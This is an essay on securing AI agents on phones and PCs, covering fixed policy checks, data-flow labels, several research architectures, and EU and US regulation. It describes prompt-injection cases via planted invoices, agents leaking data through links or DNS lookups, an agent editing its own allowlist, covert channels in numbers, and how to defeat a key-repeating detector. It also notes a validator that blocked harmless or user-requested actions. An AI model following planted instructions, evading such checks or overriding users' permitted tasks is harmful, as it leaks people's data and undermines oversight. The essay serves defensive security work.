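Some app makers don't want to leave the decision to the user alone. In May 2025, the messaging service Signal began blocking Recall by default. Recall is a Windows feature that regularly captures the screen so that users can search what they have seen. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* explains that Microsoft had given app makers no proper way to exclude their content. Signal therefore marked its window as protected, as video services do to prevent copying, so Recall captured a blank area. Users could turn off this protection, which Signal warned might interfere with screen readers and other assistive software that need to read the window.

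Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari extended the argument to agents in a December 2025 talk, *AI Agent, AI Spy*. Encryption protects a message between two phones, but an agent that can read the screen sees the message after the app has decrypted it. They wanted agents to stay out of apps unless the developers opted in. Another reason to keep agents out by default is that everyone who writes to the user has a stake in who reads the messages, but none of them sees the permission prompt. Apple likewise warned in October 2026 that Full Disk Access can compromise the privacy of the people a user communicates with.

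The case for free delegation is that the user may already read, copy and forward those messages. If she can hire a human assistant to go through her mail, an app maker needs a good reason to stop her from using software for the same work. Tsai argues that people install an agent like Muse because it can do more than Siri, and that Apple should give them a safe way to choose what to share with it. He also quotes the writer Nick Heer, who worries that Apple will exempt Siri from the requests it imposes on rivals, which is a matter for competition law. A general right to refuse agents would also let other app makers put their own interests first. For example, a shop could block an assistant that compares prices and call this a security measure.

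Refusing agents access is easiest to justify for private messages, passwords and payments, where the harm is serious and often affects other people or can't be reversed. Even there, a default that the user can change, like Signal's setting on Windows, respects the user's choice better than an outright ban. But the default protects the user only if the agent can't change it. An assistant that controls the screen could open Signal's settings and turn the protection off, unless Windows or Signal can distinguish the assistant's clicks from the user's.

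## Can the system enforce the task the user gave?

An invoice assistant can leak the user's mail even if it is well confined and its permissions are carefully chosen. Its task requires it to read mail and send messages, so each action passes its own check. The harm comes from sending particular mail to a particular recipient, and to block that, the system must determine which combinations the user's task calls for. Several research groups have designed systems to do this, but few have built and measured one.

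### Keeping enforcement outside the model

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. If a developer relies on the model to refuse planted instructions, the model becomes one of those parts. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a secure agent instead needs fixed checks outside the model. On this view, designers should treat the model as an untrusted component that may propose any action.

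One existing defence shows how a check done by a model can fail. The system gives a second model the suspect text, a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key. If the model doesn't repeat it, the system flags the text as containing planted instructions. But the key, the instruction and the planted text are all in the same context, so an attacker who knows the method can get the model to repeat the key and carry out the planted task.

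Rules that a developer writes into the prompt have the same weakness. Li and colleagues find that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. Planted text can get around the rules or change their effect, and no one can prove that the model will obey them. Ordinary code outside the model avoids this problem, because planted text may change what the model proposes but can't change the code that compares the proposal with a policy.

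Training models to resist planted text is still useful, because they then propose fewer harmful actions. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of defence.

They also analyse eleven attacks on commercial agents and list the security principles each one broke. The counts below are based on their descriptions of the individual cases.

| Principle | Attacks that broke it | Example |
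|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data goes only where someone has authorised it to go | 11 | OpenAI's Operator copied personal details from a site where the user was signed in to an attacker's page |
| Least privilege | 6 | A testing tool in the coding agent Devin could open the agent's whole file system to the internet |
| Complete mediation | 4 | Microsoft 365 Copilot searched private data and hid it in a link, with no check on either step |
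| Tamper resistance: the agent can't change its own protections | 3 | The coding agent Amp could edit the list of commands it may run without approval |
| The human weak link: people, and agents that behave like them, fall for tricks | 1 | A web page persuaded an agent to paste a command into a terminal |

The researchers chose these cases for variety, so the counts don't measure how common each failure is. But every attack broke secure information flow, even when the agent had no excess privileges. Removing excess privileges would therefore not have prevented all of the attacks.

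A list of dangerous commands is also easy to get wrong. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but not before running a common network test. The test looked up an internet address, and that lookup could carry a stolen access key to an attacker.

### A policy for one task

An agent needs different access for each task, so its policy has to come from the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access the rest of GitLab or anything else in the user's browser session.

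Contextual agent security makes an agent's policy depend on its current task. Li and colleagues cite work on this approach as an early attempt to ask operating-system questions about agents. The Progent system provides a language for writing such policies. Each rule specifies which tool call the agent may make, under what conditions, and what happens if the conditions don't hold. In plain language, a policy for the invoice task might read as follows.

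| Tool call | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read a message | It arrived this month and has an invoice attached | Refuse |
| Write to a file | It is the spreadsheet of invoice totals | Refuse |
| Send a message | The recipient is the colleague the user named, and the content is the total | Ask the user |

The system fixes the policy before the assistant opens any mail. The model then proposes tool calls, and ordinary code checks each call's name and inputs against the policy. If the planted invoice leads the model to request last year's mail, the code blocks the call because the date doesn't meet the policy's condition.

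The system can also issue the permissions as capabilities, which are tokens that exist only for this task. In AgenticOS, a design by Zhao and colleagues, each token is tied to one agent, one declared task and one chain of requests, and has a resource limit. An attacker who obtained the invoice assistant's token for messaging the colleague couldn't use it in another task.

Christodorescu and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2% on one benchmark, while the agent remained useful. This is encouraging, but attackers who study a particular policy may succeed more often than the attacks in a benchmark.

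Current products mostly leave this to users. OpenAI's documentation, for example, advises them to turn on only the connectors the current task needs. Google's Gemini disables some tools under certain conditions, but a determined attacker can get around this with several layers of planted instructions.

Follow-up requests make enforcement harder. Suppose the user next asks the assistant to send details of the largest invoice to her accountant. The assistant needs a new policy, but its context now contains the planted text. Clearing the context before deriving the new policy is safe, but then the assistant no longer knows which invoice was the largest. Extending a policy safely while untrusted text is in the context remains an open problem.

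### Separating the plan from the data

Checking individual calls still lets an invoice influence which calls the model proposes. CaMeL, a research design, removes that influence by having the agent write its plan as a program before it reads any untrusted data. Applied to the invoice task, the method would work like this:

1. The model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find this month's invoices, extract the amount from each, add the amounts, write the total in the spreadsheet, and send it to the colleague.
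2. A special interpreter, a program that carries out the plan one line at a time, fetches the invoices. A model without tools can read them to extract the amounts.
3. The interpreter treats whatever comes back as a value. Text that asks for other mail can at most produce a wrong amount, because it can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, so that it can apply rules about who may receive it.

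The plan contains no step that collects other mail, so the planted request fails before the system needs to check the recipient. Someone can also analyse the program before it runs, as with any other code.

A fixed plan blocks the attack, but it also makes the agent less flexible. If a supplier's message says that the invoice is on a website, the original program has no step for going there. In the GitLab example, an agent summarising an issue may discover that it depends on another issue and sensibly decide to read both, but a fixed plan would prevent this.

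Other designs keep the usual cycle in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. FIDES, for instance, labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and checks the labels at every step. The agent can adapt to what it finds, but the system has to monitor everything that enters the agent's context. For a routine job like the monthly invoices, the fixed plan seems better because the steps hardly change.

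### An operating-system layer that checks each action

AgenticOS would move these checks into the operating system. In this design, an agent runs in an isolated capsule and can't open files or network connections by itself. It can only request operations with a defined meaning, such as sending a message or reading a document from a list.

Before the invoice assistant starts, the system receives a manifest, a structured declaration of the assistant's task. The manifest lists the inputs the assistant may read, the outputs it may produce, network destinations, rules for data flow, and actions that need a person's approval. A builder program then creates a set of operations for this assistant alone. If the manifest doesn't mention web access, the capsule contains no operation for reaching the web.

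When the assistant asks to send the total, a policy layer compares the request with the manifest, the labels on the data, earlier requests and any approval. If everything agrees, a separate gateway sends the message. The gateway, not the assistant, holds the user's password and handles the mail protocol.

In this arrangement, the gateway composes the message itself, so it has access to the recipient and the content. A Microsoft Execution Container has access to neither, because it can detect only an encrypted connection to a permitted mail service.

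AgenticOS also examines sequences of permitted operations. Fetching a private record, summarising it, saving the summary and sending it may each be acceptable, but together they leak the record. Zhao and colleagues propose mapping these sequences in advance and requiring approval for the risky ones.

### The flow rule and the planted invoice

All these designs need a rule about where data may go. A simple version gives every piece of data a label L that lists its permitted readers, and lets the data reach a recipient r only if

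r ∈ readers(L).

When a program combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(L₁ combined with L₂) = readers(L₁) ∩ readers(L₂).

In the invoice task, only the user is initially allowed to read their mail and invoices. A total calculated from the invoices inherits that restriction, so a strict system would refuse to send it even to the colleague. The user's request therefore has to authorise an exception, called declassification, that lets the colleague read the total but nothing else in the invoices.

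| Data the assistant tries to send | Permitted readers | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This month's total | User, colleague | Colleague | Sent |
| This month's total | User, colleague | Stranger | Refused |
| A supplier's bank details | User | Colleague | Refused |
| Other mail | User | Stranger | Refused |

Suppose the system uses only this rule, without a fixed plan or a task policy. The assistant opens the planted invoice, and the model follows its instructions. The model requests the user's other mail, and the system allows it because the data stays with the user's own assistant. The model then proposes sending a message containing that mail to the stranger's address. The system looks up the permitted readers, finds only the user, and refuses to send the message, regardless of how the invoice is worded.

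The comparison is reliable only if the system takes the colleague's address from a source the attacker can't change. If the mail app updates contacts from signatures in incoming messages, an attacker might get his own address saved under the colleague's name, and the rule would let the total go to him.

The hardest part is also keeping labels accurate while the model works. In conventional software, a system can trace which inputs affected each result. No one can yet do this reliably inside a language model, so the system has to assume that everything the model has read affects everything it writes. After a few steps, nearly all output carries the strictest label, and the assistant can't send anything useful. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion and regard it as an unsolved problem for agents.

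*AgentKernel* (Zou et al.) proposes labelling individual items in an agent's memory instead of whole sessions. A session might contain a user's preference (trusted and public), a private e-mail (trusted and secret) and a passage from a website (untrusted and public). A single label for the session would make all three untrusted and secret, whereas separate labels keep the preference usable. But an attacker may be able to write text that blurs where one source ends and another begins, and the system may then label private or false data too leniently.

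In the invoice task, the system can avoid much of this difficulty by letting only a number in a fixed format leave the model's context. Even a number can carry a little hidden information. An eight-digit total has 100 million possible values, enough to encode about 26 bits, or roughly three characters of text. A misled model could use the total to pass three characters of the user's mail to the colleague, but it could not pass a whole message or send anything to the stranger. Hidden channels can also use the timing or length of messages. Zhao and colleagues accept that such channels will never disappear completely, and aim to make them slow and easy to monitor.

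### When an approved recipient gets false information

Now suppose the attacker wants to mislead the colleague and doesn't care about the user's mail. Three invoices are due, for 1,200, 1,800 and 1,200 euros, a total of 4,200 euros. Text in one of the 1,200-euro invoices leads the model to read the amount as 11,200 euros. The assistant writes a total of 14,200 euros in the spreadsheet and sends it to the colleague, who sets aside 10,000 euros too much.

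The system checks that the colleague may read the total, then sends the message. The rule controls who receives the data but doesn't check whether the data is true. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't help either, because the program runs exactly the steps the user wanted, with a wrong value in one of them.

A second label could record whether data is trustworthy. However, the system would mark both the false amount and the genuine ones as outside data, since all three come from suppliers. If it refused to send totals based on outside data, it would prevent the error but also make the task impossible.

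Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that never obeyed instructions in a document would still have to use the document's contents. Protecting against false amounts therefore requires other evidence, such as last month's invoice from the same supplier. In this example, a rule that flags any amount more than three times the supplier's usual one would catch the error, but it would miss an increase from 1,200 to 1,500 euros.

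### Aura, AgenticOS and AgentKernel compared

Zou and colleagues designed the Aura architecture after demonstrating attacks on the phone assistant Doubao. In Aura, a system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, and each app has its own agent, which receives only the details it needs for its part of the task. The system agent can't operate other companies' apps directly. A protected component called the Agent Kernel handles all communication between the agents.

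The Agent Kernel marks data from outside as tainted, along with anything the agent derives from it. It pauses sensitive actions, such as payments, reading contacts and sending data over the network, and asks the user to confirm any that would use tainted data. Another model, which Zou and colleagues call the validator, compares the remaining sensitive actions with the user's request and either allows them or asks the user.

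In the invoice task, the stranger's address and the genuine total would both be tainted, because both depend on suppliers' invoices. The user would therefore have to confirm the legitimate message each month, and could tell it from the attack only by the details in the confirmation prompt.

AgentKernel is a later and more general design by six of Aura's nine authors. It gives an agent only three routes to the outside, one each to the model, its tools and its storage, and checks every request. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool needs. The host's kernel then stops the tool, and any program it starts, from reaching any others.

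| | Aura | AgenticOS | AgentKernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it trusts | Protected phone hardware, a registry of approved agents, the validator | Isolation hardware, a very small kernel, the policy layer, whoever supplies the manifest | A registry of agents, a local security component, the host's kernel, models that check content |
| Where it enforces the task | Between agents, and at sensitive calls to Android | At every operation that leaves the capsule | On three routes out of the agent, and at calls to the host's kernel |
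| Built? | Prototype on a simulated phone | Conceptual design | Design published without measurements |
| Harmful tasks carried out | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Average time per task | About 69 seconds | Not measured | Not measured |

AgenticOS relies least on a model's judgement but would require the most new software. Aura and AgentKernel include models among the parts they trust. Zou and colleagues acknowledge in *AgentKernel* that nobody has yet established how well its checking models withstand deliberate attack, and ask whether fixed checks could replace one of those models.

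Only Aura has results to examine. In the same test, the two versions of Doubao carried out 18 and 19 of the 45 harmful tasks, and completed 27 and 26 of the 35 ordinary ones, respectively. They took between 441 and 513 seconds per task.

These results provide little evidence of how well Aura handles planted instructions. Only ten of the 45 harmful tasks involved them, and both versions of Doubao already resisted all ten, so Aura could not do better. The other 35 tasks covered topics such as ethics, offensive content, bias and private information. In one, the user asked the agent to comment approvingly on a post that contained hate speech. Refusing is reasonable, but it overrules the user's task instead of enforcing it. The 13 tasks about private information are closer to the invoice problem, and Doubao failed five or seven of them, depending on the version. Zou and colleagues don't give Aura's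 results by category.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Aura used Gemini-3-Flash and simulated apps that returned structured data, while Doubao used its own models and worked through the screen. Much of the difference in speed comes from avoiding screenshots, and real apps might respond more slowly than simulated ones. Measuring how the security checks affect performance and what they prevent would require running the same agent on the same apps with the checks on and off. The results do suggest that declared interfaces make an agent faster and more reliable, which could give app makers a reason to adopt them.

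One of Aura's two failures on ordinary tasks happened because its security validator rejected a harmless action. The test had only 35 tasks, so the true rate of such errors is very uncertain. If it were one in 35, someone who gave her phone five tasks a day would have one wrongly blocked about once a week.

### Who should write the policy?

The obvious candidates are the agent's developer, a company's administrator and the user. The developer doesn't know the task, the administrator knows the company's rules but not today's request, and the user may not know how to express a policy. AgentKernel combines their decisions by permitting only what all of them permit:

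S_effective = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context.

Here S_context is what the current situation allows. For example, the developer might let the assistant use mail, messages and the web, while the administrator permits only mail and messages inside the company. If the context permits only invoices and one colleague, the assistant gets just that. Even a careless administrator can't give it more than the developer allowed.

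But the result is still broad if all three sets are broad, and the task fails if any set omits something necessary. Zou and colleagues say they have not addressed who should write an agent's limits, how to check that a tool behaves as declared, or how to resolve conflicts between organisations.

AgenticOS has a related gap. The agent submits its own manifest, yet the security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. Unless a person or a trusted program reviews each manifest, a malicious agent could declare that its task includes sending mail to strangers.

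### Can a model derive the policy?

Most users will never write rules, so a model will probably have to turn their requests into policies. If it writes the policy from the user's request alone, it does so before reading anything from the attacker. This timing is important because using a model seems to bring back the unreliable component that the approach was meant to exclude.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes too broad a policy for 2% of tasks and that 1% of tasks include a planted instruction. If the two are independent, both happen in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of tasks, or one in 5,000, and the attacker still has to exploit the particular gap. If the model instead judges each action after reading the planted text, the attacker can choose words that make it fail. If it fails on half of the tasks with planted instructions, the attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of tasks, or one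 in 200. Writing the policy before the model reads any planted text is therefore much safer, provided that the user hasn't pasted a stranger's text into her request.

Enforcing a task doesn't make the user's request clearer. If the user has two colleagues called Anna, "Message the sum to Anna" leaves the model to choose between them. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest using models to ask the user about such gaps before the task starts. Saying which Anna they meant would take the user a few seconds and give the system a definite recipient to enforce.

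A user's request doesn't always state everything she wants. In one of Aura's tests, the user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note not to include the passcode in the message. Doubao sent the passcode anyway, while Aura's validator refused. Aura got this right by following an instruction in the data, which defences against planted text try to prevent. A sensible compromise is to let text in documents narrow a policy but never widen it. An attacker could then block a legitimate message with a false warning, but couldn't make the agent send a new one.

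Zhao and colleagues explain that no system can determine the purpose of every possible program. AgenticOS would therefore require high-risk agents to use a restricted language that can express only the operations in the manifest. An agent could still have a hidden purpose, but it would have few ways to act on it.

### How to approve exceptions

A policy that allows no exceptions would stop the assistant whenever the user changed her mind. If the system instead asks her about every small departure from the policy, she may start approving requests without reading them.

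An approval should cover only what the user agreed to. If she decides that her accountant should also have the total, the system can add the accountant as a reader of that number. It shouldn't also give the accountant access to the invoices, or to future totals unless she asks for that. AgenticOS treats approval as a system operation and records who approved what, for which purpose and under which version of the policy. The agent can't approve its own request, and an investigator can later see what the user agreed to.

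Aura has an optional mode that is faster but riskier. Once the validator has allowed one type of action, later actions of that type run immediately while the validator checks them in the background. If it finds a problem, the system alerts the user and goes back to checking actions before they run. The faster mode is acceptable only for actions the user can undo, so messages, payments and deletions should wait for the check.

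### What happens with unmodified apps?

Existing apps are the largest practical obstacle. Ordinary software can't run unmodified in an AgenticOS capsule, because the design excludes the usual ways of opening files, starting programs and using the network. Aura needs an agent or a declared interface for each app, and its test used simulated ones. AgentKernel can run beneath existing agents, but its protection fails if an agent keeps a saved password or has another way around the three routes AgentKernel controls. Its control over tools also depends on a Linux feature with limited availability on Windows and macOS.

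For browser agents, a system called ceLLMate partly avoids this problem. It checks the requests the browser sends to websites rather than individual clicks, since a click on "Send" has to produce such a request. The agent can keep using the ordinary page, but the website's developers still have to describe what the requests mean.

A platform maker could start in a similar way with the few actions that can't be undone. For the invoice task, it could leave the spreadsheet app unchanged and route outgoing messages through a gateway that holds the user's password and a list of recipients for the current task. This gateway works only if the assistant has no other way to send data, so the maker would also have to keep the assistant from operating the mail app through the screen.

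## What pushes platform makers to act early, and what holds them back?

A gateway for outgoing messages would need work from at least three companies. The operating system's maker would have to build it, the mail app's developer would have to send messages through it, and the agent's developer would have to give up other ways of sending. Most of the benefit would go to users and the people they write to. Platform makers also face conflicting legal rules, since some require them to limit access to sensitive functions and others require them to share those functions with rivals.

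### Who controls which defence

In a June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, deployers (who serve agents to users), toolmakers, third parties such as the shops an agent visits, and users. The brief doesn't list operating system makers separately, although two of the association's members, Google and Microsoft, make operating systems. It assigns sandboxing and least privilege mainly to deployers, but on a home laptop, deployers depend heavily on the sandboxes and permissions that the operating system offers.

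| Party | What it controls | Who bears the cost | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system maker | Sandboxes, permission settings, agent accounts | The maker, and developers whose apps stop working | Users and the people who write to them |
| Agent's developer | The model, the access the agent requests, checks outside the model | The developer, whose agent may do less | Users and app developers |
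| App's developer | Declared interfaces, confirmation of risky actions | The app's developer | Users, and the agent's developer, who may be a competitor |
| Employer | Which agents staff may use, and with which accounts | The employer and its staff | The employer and its customers |
| User | Which permissions to grant and which tasks to hand over | The user, in time and attention | The user and her correspondents |

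Employers have more reason than most to pay for early protection, because a company that restricts its agents loses some convenience but also avoids much of the damage from a leak. The operating system's maker has less incentive. When it narrows a mail permission, it pays for the work and gets complaints from developers whose apps break, while the people it protects rarely notice.

The possible damage grows with the trust and permissions a user has given an agent, as stated in the brief. But the user can only choose among the available settings, such as the single Windows setting for six folders.

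### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is the law most likely to force hardening before attacks become common. It applies to most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including operating systems. Makers have to assess the risks of a product, ship it with secure default settings, limit its attack surface and reduce the damage an incident can do. These design duties start on 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then is exempt from them unless its maker later changes it substantially.

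The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover older products too. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports come too late to prevent the first attack, but they could supply some of the missing evidence about harm. It is unclear whether a maker would have to report a planted invoice, because an attacker who misleads an agent into using permitted access may not have exploited any flaw in the operating system.

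Technical standards are supposed to settle details that the act leaves open, such as whether one permission may cover six folders. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, describe a draft European standard for operating systems that covers access control, memory isolation and availability. They also point out that a European standard for securing AI systems, published in December 2025, does not yet deal with the particular threats to agents.

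The US has no equivalent federal law for consumer operating systems. Early in 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for comments on the security of AI agents, and Anthropic responded on 9 March. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's existing security frameworks useful for the infrastructure around an agent, but notes that NIST didn't design its main cybersecurity framework for what agents can do. In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published security advice on MCP.

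| Instrument | Status | Effect on an operating system's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding since 11 September 2026 | It must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design | Binding from 11 December 2027 | It must limit the attack surface and set secure defaults |
| European standard for operating systems | Draft in August 2026 | Once officially recognised, following it would help show compliance |
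| EU decision on Android | Binding on Google, which has appealed | Google must open 11 features to rivals, most by 1 August 2027 |
| CAISI's request for comments | Consultation | None directly |
| NIST frameworks and NSA advice on MCP | Guidance for private companies | Voluntary, unless a contract or another law requires it |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Industry advice | Voluntary |

The two binding EU timetables fit together awkwardly because Google has to open most of the Android features at least four months before the Cyber Resilience Act's general duty to design for safety begins. Google can and should add protections sooner, but it can't rely on a finished standard for agents to show which ones are enough.

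### The dispute over Android

Google's assistant, Gemini, has deeper access to Android than assistants that users install themselves. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out how Google must change this under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how very large platforms may favour their own services. The proceedings began on 27 January 2026, and on 16 July the Commission adopted a decision that requires Google to give rivals free and equally effective access to 11 features.

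One of these is screen automation, in which an assistant operates apps in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. Others let an assistant search data from several apps in one place, call the operations that apps declare, and receive a continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

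The Commission argues that without this access rivals can't offer an assistant as useful as Gemini. Bruegel, an economic research institute, adds that most people carry one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls which assistants can compete. AI services improve with use, and a market that tips towards Google could be hard to open later. Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated market power, also supports ending exclusive access. These arguments favour rival assistants, but none of them comes from a company that makes one.

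Google replies that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already have tens of millions of daily users on Android, inside ordinary app sandboxes. Makers of Android phones can also build in assistants they have vetted, and Wolters Kluwer reports that AI companies have reached such agreements with large phone makers. But a small developer may have no such deal, which leaves its users relying on broader tools such as Android's accessibility service. A well-designed route through a separate window could be safer than those tools, so opening access doesn't always weaken security.

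Kleidermacher and Liderman are most concerned about features that Google must open to apps nobody has vetted. Six of the 11 features don't require certification, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door on Privacy* (Bologa, 2026). Some are fairly harmless, such as starting an assistant by holding the home button, but the six also include the stream from the microphone, camera and screen. The Commission refused to restrict these features because rivals need only the access that Google's own services have, though it left Google free to ask again. User consent and other system safeguards still apply.

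This part of Google's objection is strong. An app that can watch the screen and connect to the internet could leak the user's mail as she reads it, even without permission to control the screen. The certification rules cover screen automation but not this simpler kind of leak. Consent helps only if the user understands the request, and the evidence on permission prompts gives little reason to expect that she will. The scam figures in Google's argument are less relevant because they cover fraud in general, not harm from assistants with system access.

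Apple (2026) objected to the draft measures in May. It argued that only the operating system can enforce limits across all apps, and that the draft would stop Google from reducing the attack surface as the Cyber Resilience Act requires. It proposed that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out permitted actions and block harmful ones. This agent resembles the gateways in the research designs, and it would prevent assistants from having raw access to data. But it would also put the platform maker's own agent between a rival and its customers, so the platform maker could slow or refuse the rival's requests and claim it was for security.

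Many people distrust such arguments because of that possibility. FSFE's *Google Android Antitrust Ruling Shows the Next Battle is Over Who Controls Trust* (2026) recalls that the Bell System, the former US telephone monopoly, used security to argue against connecting other companies' devices to its network. Apple and Google both gain if regulators accept broad security exceptions. Some of the outside experts who signed Google's statement work for laboratories that test or certify products, so they have a commercial interest in certification too. The technical objections may still be right, but each one needs evidence that someone with less at stake can check.

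### Who decides which assistants are safe?

The final decision partly accepted Google's position. Google may require certification for the five most sensitive features used to operate apps and gather data across them. It must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when applications open. An assessment may take up to four weeks.

Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that independent certifiers could admit an app without any oversight by Google. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm. Google therefore keeps considerable control, even if it doesn't examine every app itself.

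The analysis puts more emphasis on the opposite danger, that Google will use this control against competitors. One condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for regulators to check than a list of permissions. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission rejected trust as a reason to exclude others, because outsiders can't verify it. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission probably changed course because it sees agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

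Bologa suggests tests that would make the condition more concrete. A certifier could ask an assistant to rearrange a meeting, then give it a malicious invitation, try to get it to send data to an unapproved service, and withdraw its calendar permission. Google's assistant should face the same tests. For the invoice task, a certifier could plant text in an invoice and record whether the assistant sends any mail. The conditions should state how many attempts a certifier makes and whether it adapts them. Bologa also wants assistants reassessed after updates, since a certificate is weak evidence about an assistant whose model has changed.

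Google's own services must meet any conditions it sets, which discourages it from writing rules that exempt Gemini, though it could still write rules that suit Gemini's design. Competition law also gives Google a deadline for putting agent security standards in writing, so it may speed up one part of hardening even as it widens access.

Users can opt out of certification for a particular assistant. Google fears that scammers will talk people into opting out, while supporters of open platforms see the option as a limit on Google's power to block software that people want. A delay before the opt-out takes effect would be a reasonable compromise, because it would interrupt a phone scam without stopping a determined user.

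Google said on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed the Android decision, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend some duties, but public reports suggest that this request covers only a separate decision on search data. Google therefore has to keep preparing the Android changes unless a court decides otherwise. The proceedings that produced the Android decision can't lead to fines, but a company that breaks the Digital Markets Act can be fined up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue.

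App makers can face the same question about exclusion. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation* (2026) reports that on 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' access to WhatsApp while an investigation continues. That case concerns a business interface, not an agent reading someone's screen, but a dominant app maker that refuses agents on security grounds should still expect to have to justify the refusal.

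### What money and other levers can do

Published figures don't give a reliable total for spending on research into confining AI agents on personal devices. Most cover related subjects, without showing how much went to this one. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws. In February 2025, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. Apple, Google and Microsoft publish research spending only for the whole company.

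In October 2025, Apple raised its top bug bounty to $2 million, for attacks comparable to the most advanced spyware, and Google offered up to $30,000 for flaws in its AI products, including ones that make an assistant take harmful actions. The gap partly reflects how hard the spyware attacks are to build, so it doesn't measure the companies' priorities. Bounties help find individual flaws, but they don't reward redesigning a permission system.

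Liability could make companies pay for more of the harm they now leave to users. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for damage caused by a defect without proving negligence. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data, not a privacy violation alone. A user might have a claim if an agent's defect destroyed her family photos, but if her invoice assistant leaked her mail, she would need to rely on other law, such as data protection rules. She would also have to show what went wrong, which is difficult without trustworthy logs.

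Large buyers can get results sooner by demanding sandboxes, expiring permissions and protected logs before they sign a contract. US federal agencies already have to apply NIST security controls that are voluntary for most companies, so a standard can gain force through government purchases. Buyers can also decline to use agents for some work. The AI Now Institute advises organisations to keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, because it doubts that deployers can fully repair weaknesses in a model's design. Home users benefit from large buyers' demands only if the maker includes the protections in the ordinary version.

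A platform maker that restricts agents when its competitors don't may lose users to them. A common standard removes much of that risk by applying to every platform maker. But standards take years to write, and one that prescribes a single design could become outdated as agents change. Testing results instead, such as whether a certifier can get private mail out of an assistant, would leave engineers freer to choose the method.

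Procurement is probably the fastest way to get inexpensive measures such as sandboxes and logs adopted, while standards would probably reach the most platforms. Grants are better suited to problems that no company can yet solve by buying or mandating a product, such as tracking the origin of data through a model. Grants could also pay outside researchers to attack the new containers and to measure how many harmful permission requests users refuse, because platform makers have little commercial reason to publish bad results from either test.
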